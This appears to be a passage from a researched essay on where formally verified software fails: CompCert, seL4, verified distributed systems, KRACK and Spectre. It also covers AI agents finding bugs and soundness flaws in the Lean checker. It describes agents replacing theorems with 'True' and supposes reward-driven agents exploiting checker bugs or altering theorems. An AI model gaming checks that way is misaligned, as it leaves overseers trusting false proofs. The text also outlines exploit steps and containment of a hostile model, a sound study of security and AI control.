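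The tail-call bug is more surprising because CompCert's optimisations all have proofs. A tail call is a call that a function makes as its last action, and the optimisation reuses the calling function's stack space for the called function. The formal model probably did not fully describe how a function stores a variable number of arguments, so the proof went through even though the argument list was still in use.

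An incorrect model can also be harmless until someone changes the compiler. Some of CompCert's internal instructions use extra registers for temporary values, and the processor model must list those registers so that the compiler doesn't keep anything important in them. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the lists for several processors were incomplete. These omissions seem to have caused no wrong code, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the missing registers.

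But some of the instructions used the register that holds the return address. A common optimisation skips saving that address in functions that call no others. If a developer had added this optimisation for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, every proof would still have succeeded, but some functions would have lost their return addresses.

Tests can catch such errors because they run the compiled program instead of relying on the model. The test suite for CompCert-KVX includes random programs from Csmith and YARPGen. The developers compile each program with both GCC and CompCert-KVX, run both compiled versions on a simulated processor and compare the checksums. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how developers combine such tests with proofs when they extend CompCert.

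CompCert's proof also relies on a formal definition of C, which itself needs testing. Campbell's *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C* presents an executable version of that definition, so that people can check it against test suites. In a reply to Regehr's earlier post, Leroy wrote that Csmith was also useful for testing the definition, and that it had found many missing cases that made the back end stop with an internal error.

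Recent releases fix the same kinds of problems. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) corrected a crash on Arm functions with many floating-point arguments. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) fixed minor errors in the compile-time evaluation of constant expressions and corrected how the front end converts `switch` values to the right type. The first wrong-code bug Csmith found in CompCert, 16 years earlier, was also a front-end mistake about integer types.

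## Flaws found where proofs do not reach

Most of CompCert's errors were in code or processor models that its proof left out, and other verified systems have had flaws in similar places. A proof may rest on a false assumption about the hardware, cover only some versions of a program, exclude the code that connects the program to a network, or omit a property that nobody thought to state. Engineers can close some of these gaps by testing or by proving more, but nobody knows how to close others, such as the one in the mathematics behind encryption.

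### A false assumption about caches

On 22 July 2026, the seL4 Foundation released version 16.0.0 of the kernel, which fixed a flaw that let a program crash the whole system. Every earlier release for 32-bit Arm had the flaw, except in the mode that supports virtual machines. The flaw affected the only configuration for which the foundation lists every proof.

A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in caches. A program sometimes needs the kernel to write those copies back or discard them, for instance before a network card reads the memory. In seL4, the program makes this request with its capability to a frame, a fixed-size block of memory. An attacker could turn the request into a crash:

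1. The attacker's program maps a frame into its address space, and the frame's capability records the address.
2. The program removes the page table that held the frame's entry. The address no longer leads to any memory, but the capability still records it.
3. The program asks the kernel for a cache operation on the frame.
4. The kernel runs the operation on the recorded address without checking that the frame is still mapped. The processor raises a fault inside the kernel, and the system crashes.

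seL4's proofs assume that cache operations are correct and don't alter the kernel's own behaviour. Under that assumption step 4 is harmless, so the specification had no reason to require the missing check. The theorem is still true, but real processors did not meet one of its conditions. In March 2026, Heiser had listed the absence of kernel crashes among the consequences of seL4's verification. The same article mentions that the proof depends on assumptions, and four months later one of them turned out to be false.

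Whether an attacker could use the flaw depended on how engineers had built the system. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for systems whose components are fixed in advance, don't give components the capabilities the attack needs. But any component that holds free memory could create threads with those capabilities, and systems that start new programs while running usually contain such a component.

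Version 16.0.0 of seL4 also fixed a leak between virtual machines. When an operating system uses an Arm processor to translate an address, the processor puts the result in a register called PAR_EL1. The kernel should save this register whenever it switches between virtual machines, but seL4 did not. If the switch came after one guest had written to the register but before it read the result, another guest could overwrite the value. The developers rated the flaw as medium because it needs precise timing and doesn't affect ordinary programs.

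The leak affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that context switching is correct. seL4 for 64-bit Arm gained an integrity proof in April 2025, but for the next 15 months one virtual machine could change another's register, which the proof was meant to rule out. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for the same configuration a month after the fix, under the same published assumptions.

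### Versions without a proof

The most dangerous flaw that the developers fixed in seL4 16.0.0 was in a version nobody had verified. On 64-bit x86 processors, seL4 can run virtual machines, each managed by a monitor program. A malicious guest could not exploit the flaw alone, but together with a malicious monitor it could make the processor refuse to enter the virtual machine. The kernel's recovery code would then jump to an address the attacker chose and run whatever was there with full hardware privilege.

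The HACMS Red Team, working from inside the Linux partition, was looking for an escape like this, though this flaw didn't exist then. According to its release notes, seL4 added support for 64-bit virtual machines on x86 in version 13.0.0 (2024), and the flaw affected every version from 13.0.0 until the fix.

Together with seL4's version 14.0.0 notes (2025), the notes for these releases list seven security flaws:

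| Release with the fix | Flaw | Effect | Verified versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Interrupt for a virtual processor that has no thread, multicore Arm | Crash | No |
| 13.0.0 | Cache operation on a page without write permission, 64-bit Arm | Crash | No |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written through to main memory, some Arm platforms | Old contents still visible when a program bypasses the cache | Not stated |
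| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Wrong bookkeeping for virtual processors, x86 | Crash | No |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Cache operation on unmapped memory, 32-bit Arm | Crash | Yes |
| 16.0.0 | Failed entry to a virtual machine, 64-bit x86 | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | No |
| 16.0.0 | PAR_EL1 not saved, Arm with virtual machines | One guest changes another's register | Yes |

The developers rated five of these seven flaws critical, and four of those five affected only unverified versions. Three of the seven involve caches. The developers fixed the 64-bit crash in 2024 and the closely similar 32-bit crash two years later, so the first failure didn't lead anyone straight to the second, even though both involved the same assumption.

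None of the seven is a mismatch between proved C code and its specification. The closest candidate is a lesser fault fixed in version 14.0.0. When a monitor wrote to a virtual machine's timer registers, the kernel sometimes restored the old values afterwards. Alison Felizzi found the fault, and Ryan Barry found it independently while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. The 64-bit Arm kernel already had a proof of functional correctness, which had not exposed the fault. Either the fault lay in register handling that the proof assumed was correct, or the specification contained the same mistake as the code. The notes don't include enough detail to tell which.

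Some wrong assumptions about hardware are harmless. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noticed that seL4 was sending Arm's Cortex-A9 chip instructions documented only for the Cortex-A8. As far as the developers can tell, the A9 ignored them.

In *Vulnerability report process*, a discussion on seL4's forum, a contributor writes that people often want to deploy unverified configurations, and wants to support these with at least the confidence that other well-engineered software deserves. That aim is reasonable, but a customer who hears that a product runs on seL4 may expect far stronger assurance.

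### Code that connects verified programs to the world

A verified server needs an operating system to send its messages and store its files, whereas a kernel relies on little outside code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers, so that the service survives if one fails. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, make the copies behave like a single server. The third, Chapar, gives a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which anyone who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause.

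The researchers read the code and documentation, disturbed the network and the file system with a fuzzer, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

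One of the Verdi bugs let a client inject commands by requesting a key whose name contained a line break followed by the text of a second request. The connecting code passed the name on unchanged, so the server received two requests and sent two replies where the client expected one. The client treated the extra reply as the answer to its next request. In the test, a request for `key1` returned the value of `key2`, and later answers were also one behind. The client would have received the wrong data even if the proved protocol had handled both requests correctly.

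In Chapar, the connecting code broke the underlying algorithm's assumption of reliable delivery. The servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose client A sets an entry to "NA" and then to "Request", and client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" elsewhere. If the network delivers A's first packet again, the server applies the old update a second time. Client C can then read "Reply" but find "NA" where the request should be, which violates causal consistency. If a packet was lost, clients of the server that should have received it would never see that update and might miss later ones too.

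Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. Nothing in the proof itself can protect against that.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including errors in the protocols. They found no protocol errors, whereas their review of known bugs in mature unverified systems found many. Their sample of three prototypes and 16 bugs is small. They also concentrated on the servers' source code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere. But developers had confirmed or fixed nearly all the bugs they reported.

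Proving the code, as these projects did, goes further than proving a design. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a published formal specification, but many of its implementations are unverified. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues that starting from a formal specification prevents an enormous number of bugs, but that the finished code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

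File systems have had the same trouble with connecting code. Researchers at MIT built FSCQ and proved in Coq that it recovers correctly after a crash. In 2018, Jayashree Mohan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested file systems by running short sequences of operations and simulating a crash after each one. They found that FSCQ could lose data after a program had called `fdatasync`, which is meant to ensure that data has reached the disk. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that links FSCQ's Haskell program to C. The testers could find the bug without knowing the proof because their method required only a list of operations and a clear idea of what should survive a crash.

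### Properties that nobody stated

IronFleet's specification had a bug because it didn't require the server to execute each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a request to add one to a counter, a server that added two would still have met the specification. The bug caused no wrong answers in the tests. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists specifications that require too little among the ways a verified system can have bugs.

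The best-known case is the KRACK attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks at the time. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Their proof covered the protocol's design, not the programs that implement it. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven broke the encryption even though both proven properties still held.

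After the third message, the device installs the key, sends the fourth message and starts encrypting data. It numbers its packets and uses the key and the packet number to compute a keystream, a string of bits that it combines with the data. It must never use the same number twice with the same key. The attack makes it do so:

1. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point blocks the fourth message.
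2. The access point, having received no answer, sends the third message again, as the standard tells it to.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets its packet number.
4. The device encrypts its next packet with a keystream that it has already used.

If k is the keystream, p₁ and p₂ are the two packets, and ⊕ is the operation that combines bits, the attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k. Combining them cancels the keystream:

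c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet therefore learns the contents of the other. Many packets are easy to guess because network software sends a lot of standard text.

The attacker never learns the key, and each side is still talking to the partner it expects, so both proved properties hold. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proof had not modelled when a device installs the key. It therefore lacked the requirement that a device must not install the same key twice. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues analysed a much more detailed model that included key installation and packet numbers, and proved that WPA2 with the repairs resists these attacks.

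A missing requirement is harder to look for than a false assumption, because it doesn't appear on any list.

### What the hardware reveals

The seL4 team did know that its confidentiality theorem left out timing. The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, showed how much an attacker can learn that way. Consider this line:

`if (i < n) y = B[64 * A[i]];`

The check keeps the program from reading past the end of A, which has n elements. But if the processor can predict the result of a check, it runs ahead without waiting for it. An attacker who can choose i first supplies many valid values, so that the processor will predict that the check succeeds. Then the attacker supplies an i that points past the end of A to a secret byte, for example 7. The processor reads the 7 and fetches B[448] into the cache before the check finishes. When the check fails, the processor discards the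 result, but B[448] stays in the cache. The attacker times accesses to B, finds that position 448 is unusually fast, and divides 448 by 64 to recover the secret.

The program remains functionally correct throughout, because at the instruction level it never read the secret. seL4's confidentiality theorem also fails to cover timing leaks. If another partition's secret is 7 in one run and 8 in the other, the theorem can treat the two final states as identical even though an observer with a clock could tell them apart. Heiser explains that instruction-set descriptions deliberately omit timing, so a proof based on them can't rule out such leaks.

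seL4's developers added defences against Spectre and the related Meltdown attack on x86 in version 9.0.0, according to the project's seL4 releases page. Such defences deal with known attacks one at a time. In 2019, Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed a more general approach called time protection. Memory protection gives each partition its own memory, and time protection does something similar for the hardware state that affects speed:

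- The kernel divides large caches by giving each partition memory that occupies a different part of the cache.
- It clears small caches and the processor's record of past guesses whenever it switches partitions, since these can't be divided.
- It waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition, because the time needed for clearing could itself reveal what the last one did.
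- It gives each partition its own copy of the kernel's code, so that partitions don't leave traces for each other there.

This makes a proof about timing more feasible than it sounds. The proof has to show that a partition's speed depends only on hardware state that belongs to that partition or that the kernel has reset, which doesn't require modeling how many cycles each instruction takes. It would still need an accurate list of all the hardware state that affects speed, and a processor that lets the kernel reset that state.

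Even complete time protection would not stop Meltdown. The attacking program reads the kernel's memory while the processor is executing instructions out of order, then times its own memory accesses to recover the data. Both steps can happen before the next switch, so clearing the caches at the switch comes too late. Operating systems stop Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from the program's address space, so the processor cannot fetch it.

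Other hardware faults don't involve timing. Heiser gives the example of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring cells. This affects the proof in the same way as a cosmic ray, except that an attacker can cause it deliberately.

### Unproved mathematics

The rebuilt quadcopter dropped every message that lacked valid authentication, and its designers assumed that the cryptography was sound. Engineers can verify that a program implements a cryptographic algorithm correctly. They can often also prove that anyone who could forge a signature efficiently could also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. For widely used signature schemes, nobody has proved that this problem is hard. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. People believe these problems are hard because many mathematicians have tried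 and failed to solve them efficiently, which is the same kind of evidence as an unsuccessful red-team test.

This trust can collapse suddenly. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was still a candidate in the US government's search for cryptography that resists quantum computers, and the mathematical problem its security relied on had withstood about a decade of study. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven found an efficient way to solve that problem. For the smallest proposed key size, their program recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. A verified implementation of SIKE would still have been correct, but it would no longer have kept keys secret. The quantum-resistant standards that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2024 rely on different problems, involving lattices and hash functions, but nobody has proved that those are hard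 either.

If someone learned to forge the signatures that a verified aircraft accepts, the proof that it drops unauthenticated messages would still hold, but the forged commands would pass the check and the aircraft would carry them out. Engineers can limit the damage by making the signature algorithm easy to replace, but they can't remove the assumption that signatures are unforgeable by verifying more code.

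### Does verification fail, or does it move the attacker?

The study of distributed systems started an argument on a mailing list for safety engineers within days of its publication, under the heading *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. José Miguel Faria (2017) stressed that the bugs were where verified code connected to other components and that the protocols had none. Derek Jones (2017) was unimpressed by the contrast with unverified systems, and thought that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other means to find out which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources.

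Jones has a point, because neither Fonseca and colleagues nor the Csmith researchers compared projects with equal budgets. A team that spent seL4's 11 person-years of proof effort on testing might also have produced a very reliable kernel. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) also report considerable disagreement about whether building software with machine-checked proofs is practical.

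Whether or not the proof was worth the effort, the evidence favours Faria on where the remaining bugs are. All 16 bugs were outside the proved protocols, and both of the seL4 flaws known to affect verified versions fell under assumptions that the project had already published. The code and tools at the boundaries of the proofs usually amounted to a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, so developers can aim their tests there. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts, mainly at the boundaries, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For version 17.0.0, the seL4 Foundation similarly audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover.

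The remaining attack surface can be large, and the list of assumptions can be incomplete. The single assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts covers an entire processor. The requirement that KRACK exploited wasn't on any list until someone had broken it. A listed assumption can also be false. seL4's developers had published their assumption about caches, but the crash on 32-bit Arm was still in every release before July 2026.

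## AI agents searching verified programs and proof checkers

The HACMS Red Team worked by hand and with the analysis tools of the 2010s, and Csmith generated its programs without using information about the compiler it tested. AI agents can now read a program's source code, guess where it is weak, write a test for the guess, and repeat this for days. If verified software has a good record only because earlier searches were weak, agents should soon find the flaws those searches missed.

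### What agents found in Linux and Android

Agents have found many flaws in Linux, which has no proof of correctness. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reported that an OpenAI model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, a third of which people were already discussing in public. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed. One runs the attacker's code on a remote Linux machine without any action by the machine's user.

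Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. The published entries include two cases in which the Linux kernel uses memory after releasing it, which lets a local user gain extra privileges. A proof like seL4's excludes such errors. In December, Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Claude had found more than a hundred violations in a Linux checker, apparently the one that decides whether small programs written for eBPF may run inside the kernel.

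These numbers are of limited use for judging seL4, because its small size would protect it to some extent even without a proof. Linux has roughly 40 million lines of code, so 1,000 issues is about one per 40,000 lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines of unverified code, about the size of seL4, would contain 0.25 issues on average. The true rate must be higher, since no search finds everything.

Android's pKVM is a closer comparison. It is a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, and is far smaller than Linux. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), an agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote executable specifications for pKVM in C and found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some broke the rules about which virtual machine owns which memory, and some could leak a guest's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's own. Even small,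 security-critical isolation code can therefore contain serious bugs that an agent can find.

### No published search of seL4 or CompCert

Nobody appears to have published a comparable AI-led search of seL4 or CompCert. The closest thing for seL4 is the audit for version 17.0.0, which came out after Proofcraft finished its confidentiality proof in August 2026. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed in this release. The announcement doesn't give their number or severity, or mention whether an AI model found them.

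The release concentrated on unverified configurations and on code that the proofs leave out. This fits the earlier pattern, but the agents may have looked mainly at what the proofs don't cover, as a sensible attacker would, so it isn't evidence that they attacked the proved C code and failed.

The published work on compilers concerns ones that haven't been formally verified. For example, SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search for miscompilations in LLVM and NVIDIA's low-level compiler.

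### The lean-zip test

The best published test of an AI agent against verified software used a much younger program. lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems is that decompression undoes compression. For any data d smaller than 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level k:

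decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

A library that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send one made by hand. lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the process, such as the DEFLATE compression format and the checksum that detects damaged data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes using a Claude agent to search the library for bugs in April 2026. Gopinathan first deleted all the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Gopinathan also removed the library's option to call the original zlib, which is written in C, so that only the Lean code remained.

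The agent chose its own methods and worked overnight. It built versions of the program that report memory errors and undefined behaviour as they happen. It also ran static analysis tools, wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities, and started 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it, exposing two bugs.

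Both bugs start in the code that reads ZIP archives, a part of the library that no theorem had covered. A ZIP file records the length of each compressed item, and lean-zip passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the file. Ordinary unzip programs make that comparison. A 156-byte file with a recorded item length of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash.

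The second, more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. If the length in the file is the largest possible, n = 2^64 − 1, the sum exceeds the limit for 64-bit numbers and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but allows up to 2^64 − 1 bytes to be read from the file into that space. This is the same mistake as in the midpoint function, and here it causes a buffer overflow. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that time and could affect other programs that read a length from an untrusted file.

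The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Without knowing about the proofs, it called the library "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". Gopinathan compares the result to Csmith's because the errors in both cases were outside the proved part.

I'd be wrong to credit the theorems with all of this, however.

Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, proved or not, and even the unproved archive parser had no memory errors of its own. The tools could detect crashes and memory errors but not wrong output, so they hardly tested the properties that had been proved. The search was also short. If each fuzzer used one processor core, it took about 13 days of processor time, less than 1 percent of what the Csmith researchers used to test CompCert.

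### Bugs in the proof checkers

An agent can also attack the proof checker by looking for a soundness bug, an error that lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof ruins the checker's guarantee because every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can prove 0 = 1 can also prove that a faulty program is correct.

Proof assistants had soundness bugs before AI models looked for them. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) mentions some in Isabelle, which Paulson created, and several in Rocq that involved recursive functions. Agents have made these bugs much easier to find. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq in 2026. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that in July Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to make Lean accept a proof of any theorem, and that the developers released a fix on 22 July.

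Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

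Kumar's file had no "sorry" and no added axioms. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

### How the false disproof passed two checkers

Lean normally translates what a user writes into a low-level proof, rejecting badly formed expressions, and passes the result to the checker. But users can also write metaprograms, like the one in the Collatz file, that build low-level proofs and pass them directly to the checker.

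The error in the official checker involved nested types. Lean lets users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because it refers to itself inside another type, the list. To handle it, the checker generates an auxiliary type, in this case one for lists of trees.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, and Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explain how the attack worked. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, and Jonathan Brossard wrote a security advisory about the bug. In outline:

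1. The file contained a meaningless expression. It asked for the first field of a structure of type C, but applied this to a value of a different type, W.
2. The file put the expression into a nested type, as a parameter that none of the type's fields used.
3. The official checker generated the auxiliary type. The unused parameter did not appear in it, so the checker never examined the expression.
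4. nanoda did examine the expression. But the version that Kumar used did not compare the structure's name, C, with the value's type, W, so it found nothing wrong.
5. The file could now pass off a value of one type as a value of another. Brossard adds that this took two expressions with the same hash, a short number that the checker uses to compare expressions quickly. From this confusion, the file derived a contradiction.
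6. The negation of the Collatz conjecture follows from the contradiction, as any statement would.

Gopinathan, who had run the lean-zip test, reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

The two bugs were unrelated. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

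Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in a million bad proofs, and their errors are independent. A bad proof produced by accident would then get past both about once in a trillion times. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can search for a proof that fools both. A second checker still helps, because the attacker needs two bugs instead of one, but it reduces the risk by much less than a factor of a million. Checkers can also share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the official one because its developer had copied that part of the design.

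Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official checker, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz file. Two of the five could also let false proofs past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest, unless the user also ran another checker. A follow-up fix in *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) tightened the rules for nested types again.

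A Lean user can also be misled without any bug in the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an error that the security company found with GPT-5.6. When a program tried to read one byte at an enormous position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction. Such a proof must rely on compiled code, and Lean then lists an extra axiom, which a careful reader would notice.

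### When a soundness bug matters

People writing ordinary proofs are very unlikely to run into these bugs. Triggering the bugs in Lean's checker required a metaprogram that sent it something Lean's normal translation would have rejected. An honest mistake usually results in a proof that fails.

Suppose a company rewards an agent for each accepted proof and asks it to prove that a program meets its specification, but the program has a bug that violates the specification. The theorem is false, so it has no valid proof. If the agent returns an accepted proof, it must have exploited an error in the checker, added a false assumption or changed the theorem. The harder the company pushes the agent to find a proof, the more likely it is to do one of these things.

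A dishonest supplier could do the same on purpose. Brossard points out that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof linking the specification to the implementation. If a supplier had used Lean for this, the customer would need to recheck the proof with the repaired version. The attack could also come from a library the project uses, without the supplier's knowledge.

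After the Collatz file, de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening." But the file does not show an agent cheating on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the worry about sneaky agents has so far been theoretical. He had seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look like unprompted attempts.

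Breitner was well placed to hear of such a case, but he would not have heard about an exploit that nobody noticed. Agents have also taken easier shortcuts that don't require a soundness bug, such as replacing theorems with "True" in the Lean translation of CompCert.

### Checkers with their own proofs

De Moura rejected a proposal to restrict metaprogramming in Lean, because an attacker could still write the compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The checker has to run in a separate process and reject bad proofs on its own, whatever program produced them.

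Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working on one for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean, so people can reason about it in Lean. But its proof did not yet cover the types used in the Collatz file's exploit. De Moura expects that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

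On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude for a checker that would be quicker to build and would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This is like checking each output of a compiler pass instead of proving the pass correct. The checker worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks.

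Its successor, con-leche, has a proof that covers every run. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof gives each Lean expression e a meaning [e] in set theory. In simplified form:

if con-leche accepts that e has type t, then [e] ∈ [t]

In Lean, a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. The statement False corresponds to the empty set. An accepted proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

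The guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent and that Lean's compiler and runtime translate and run con-leche correctly. The second assumption is a practical worry because the lean-zip overflow and the Trail of Bits error were both in that supporting code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, refines the original algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a bad proof would probably not pass both checkers.

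There is also some circularity, because the official checker checked con-leche's proof. A soundness bug in that checker could in principle have let a faulty proof through, though other checkers can examine the same proof.

con-leche costs nothing in speed. It needs about 0.69 times as many processor instructions as the official checker and gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included four additional checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command runs them all on a project. In November 2026, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

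De Moura writes that the present way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest proof projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and at least one project has more than 50 million.

### Paulson's case for a smaller checker

Paulson thinks the design of Lean and Rocq makes these bugs more likely. Their checkers have built-in rules for data types, recursion or pattern matching, and each rule is another place for a mistake. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few basic principles and derive the rest. Before Isabelle accepts the definition of a recursive function, it has to prove that such a function exists. A bug in the code that constructs this proof makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem.

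Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Half a century ago, Robin Milner introduced a design in which a program can create a theorem only by calling functions that apply the rules of logic, so it doesn't have to store the proof. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to anyone who cares most about soundness.

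Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs found with OpenAI's model. People had searched for those bugs deliberately, so nanoda did not prevent a mistake in ordinary use. But the concern here is deliberate attacks, and stored proofs let a separate program do the checking, away from any code the attacker controls.

Paulson's argument about size still seems right. The Collatz bug was in the handling of nested types, which Isabelle keeps outside its checker. Breitner considers the theory behind Lean's nested types sound but agrees that the bookkeeping is so intricate that mistakes are likely. Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic, which brings them somewhat closer to Paulson's position. The number of known bugs is a poor guide to which system is safer, because it also depends on how hard people have searched each one.

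### Consequences for CompCert and seL4

Rocq checks CompCert's proof, and Isabelle checks seL4's. A soundness bug in either proof checker matters only if it has hidden a real error in the verified code. The bug alone does not let an attacker into a drone or make CompCert miscompile a program.

The original proofs are unlikely to rely on a soundness bug. People wrote them over several years, before AI models could search for such bugs, and they wanted to know whether their programs worked. CompCert is somewhat more exposed to these bugs than seL4, because Rocq's checker has more built in than Isabelle's. But its developers can run the whole proof through a repaired version of Rocq, and any step that relied on one of the seven bugs should then fail. The translation into Lean also lets a different program check the proof. For seL4, false assumptions about hardware remain a more pressing concern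 than bugs in Isabelle, as the crash on 32-bit Arm illustrates.

The risk is greater for new proofs, because agents now write many of them. Developers who accept an agent's proof should treat it as untrusted code. They should run the checker in a separate process, use more than one checker, and confirm that the agent has not altered the theorem or the definitions it depends on.

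## Proved limits for the software around an AI model

The HACMS engineers left the quadcopter's copy of Linux unverified and relied on the kernel to limit what Linux could reach. Engineers can treat an AI model the same way. Nobody has a precise specification of everything a language model should do, but the model only produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and engineers can specify what that software should do and prove that it does it.

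seL4's integrity theorem would limit a program under a hostile model's control just as it limits Linux. The model itself would usually run elsewhere, because it needs graphics processors (GPUs), and these tend to access memory directly, which the kernel's proofs assume devices don't do.

Even with this isolation, the kernel delivers any message that a partition sends through a permitted channel, and most of an assistant's useful work consists of such messages. Engineers therefore also need rules about what the assistant can send, who can receive it, and where the contents can come from.

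### What a boundary can check

Software at the boundary can enforce a rule exactly if the rule refers only to things the software can observe. These include which tool the model wants to use, with what inputs, where each input came from, and what the assistant has already done. Here are some rules that engineers could write as precise specifications:

- The process can read files in one folder and connect to two named servers.
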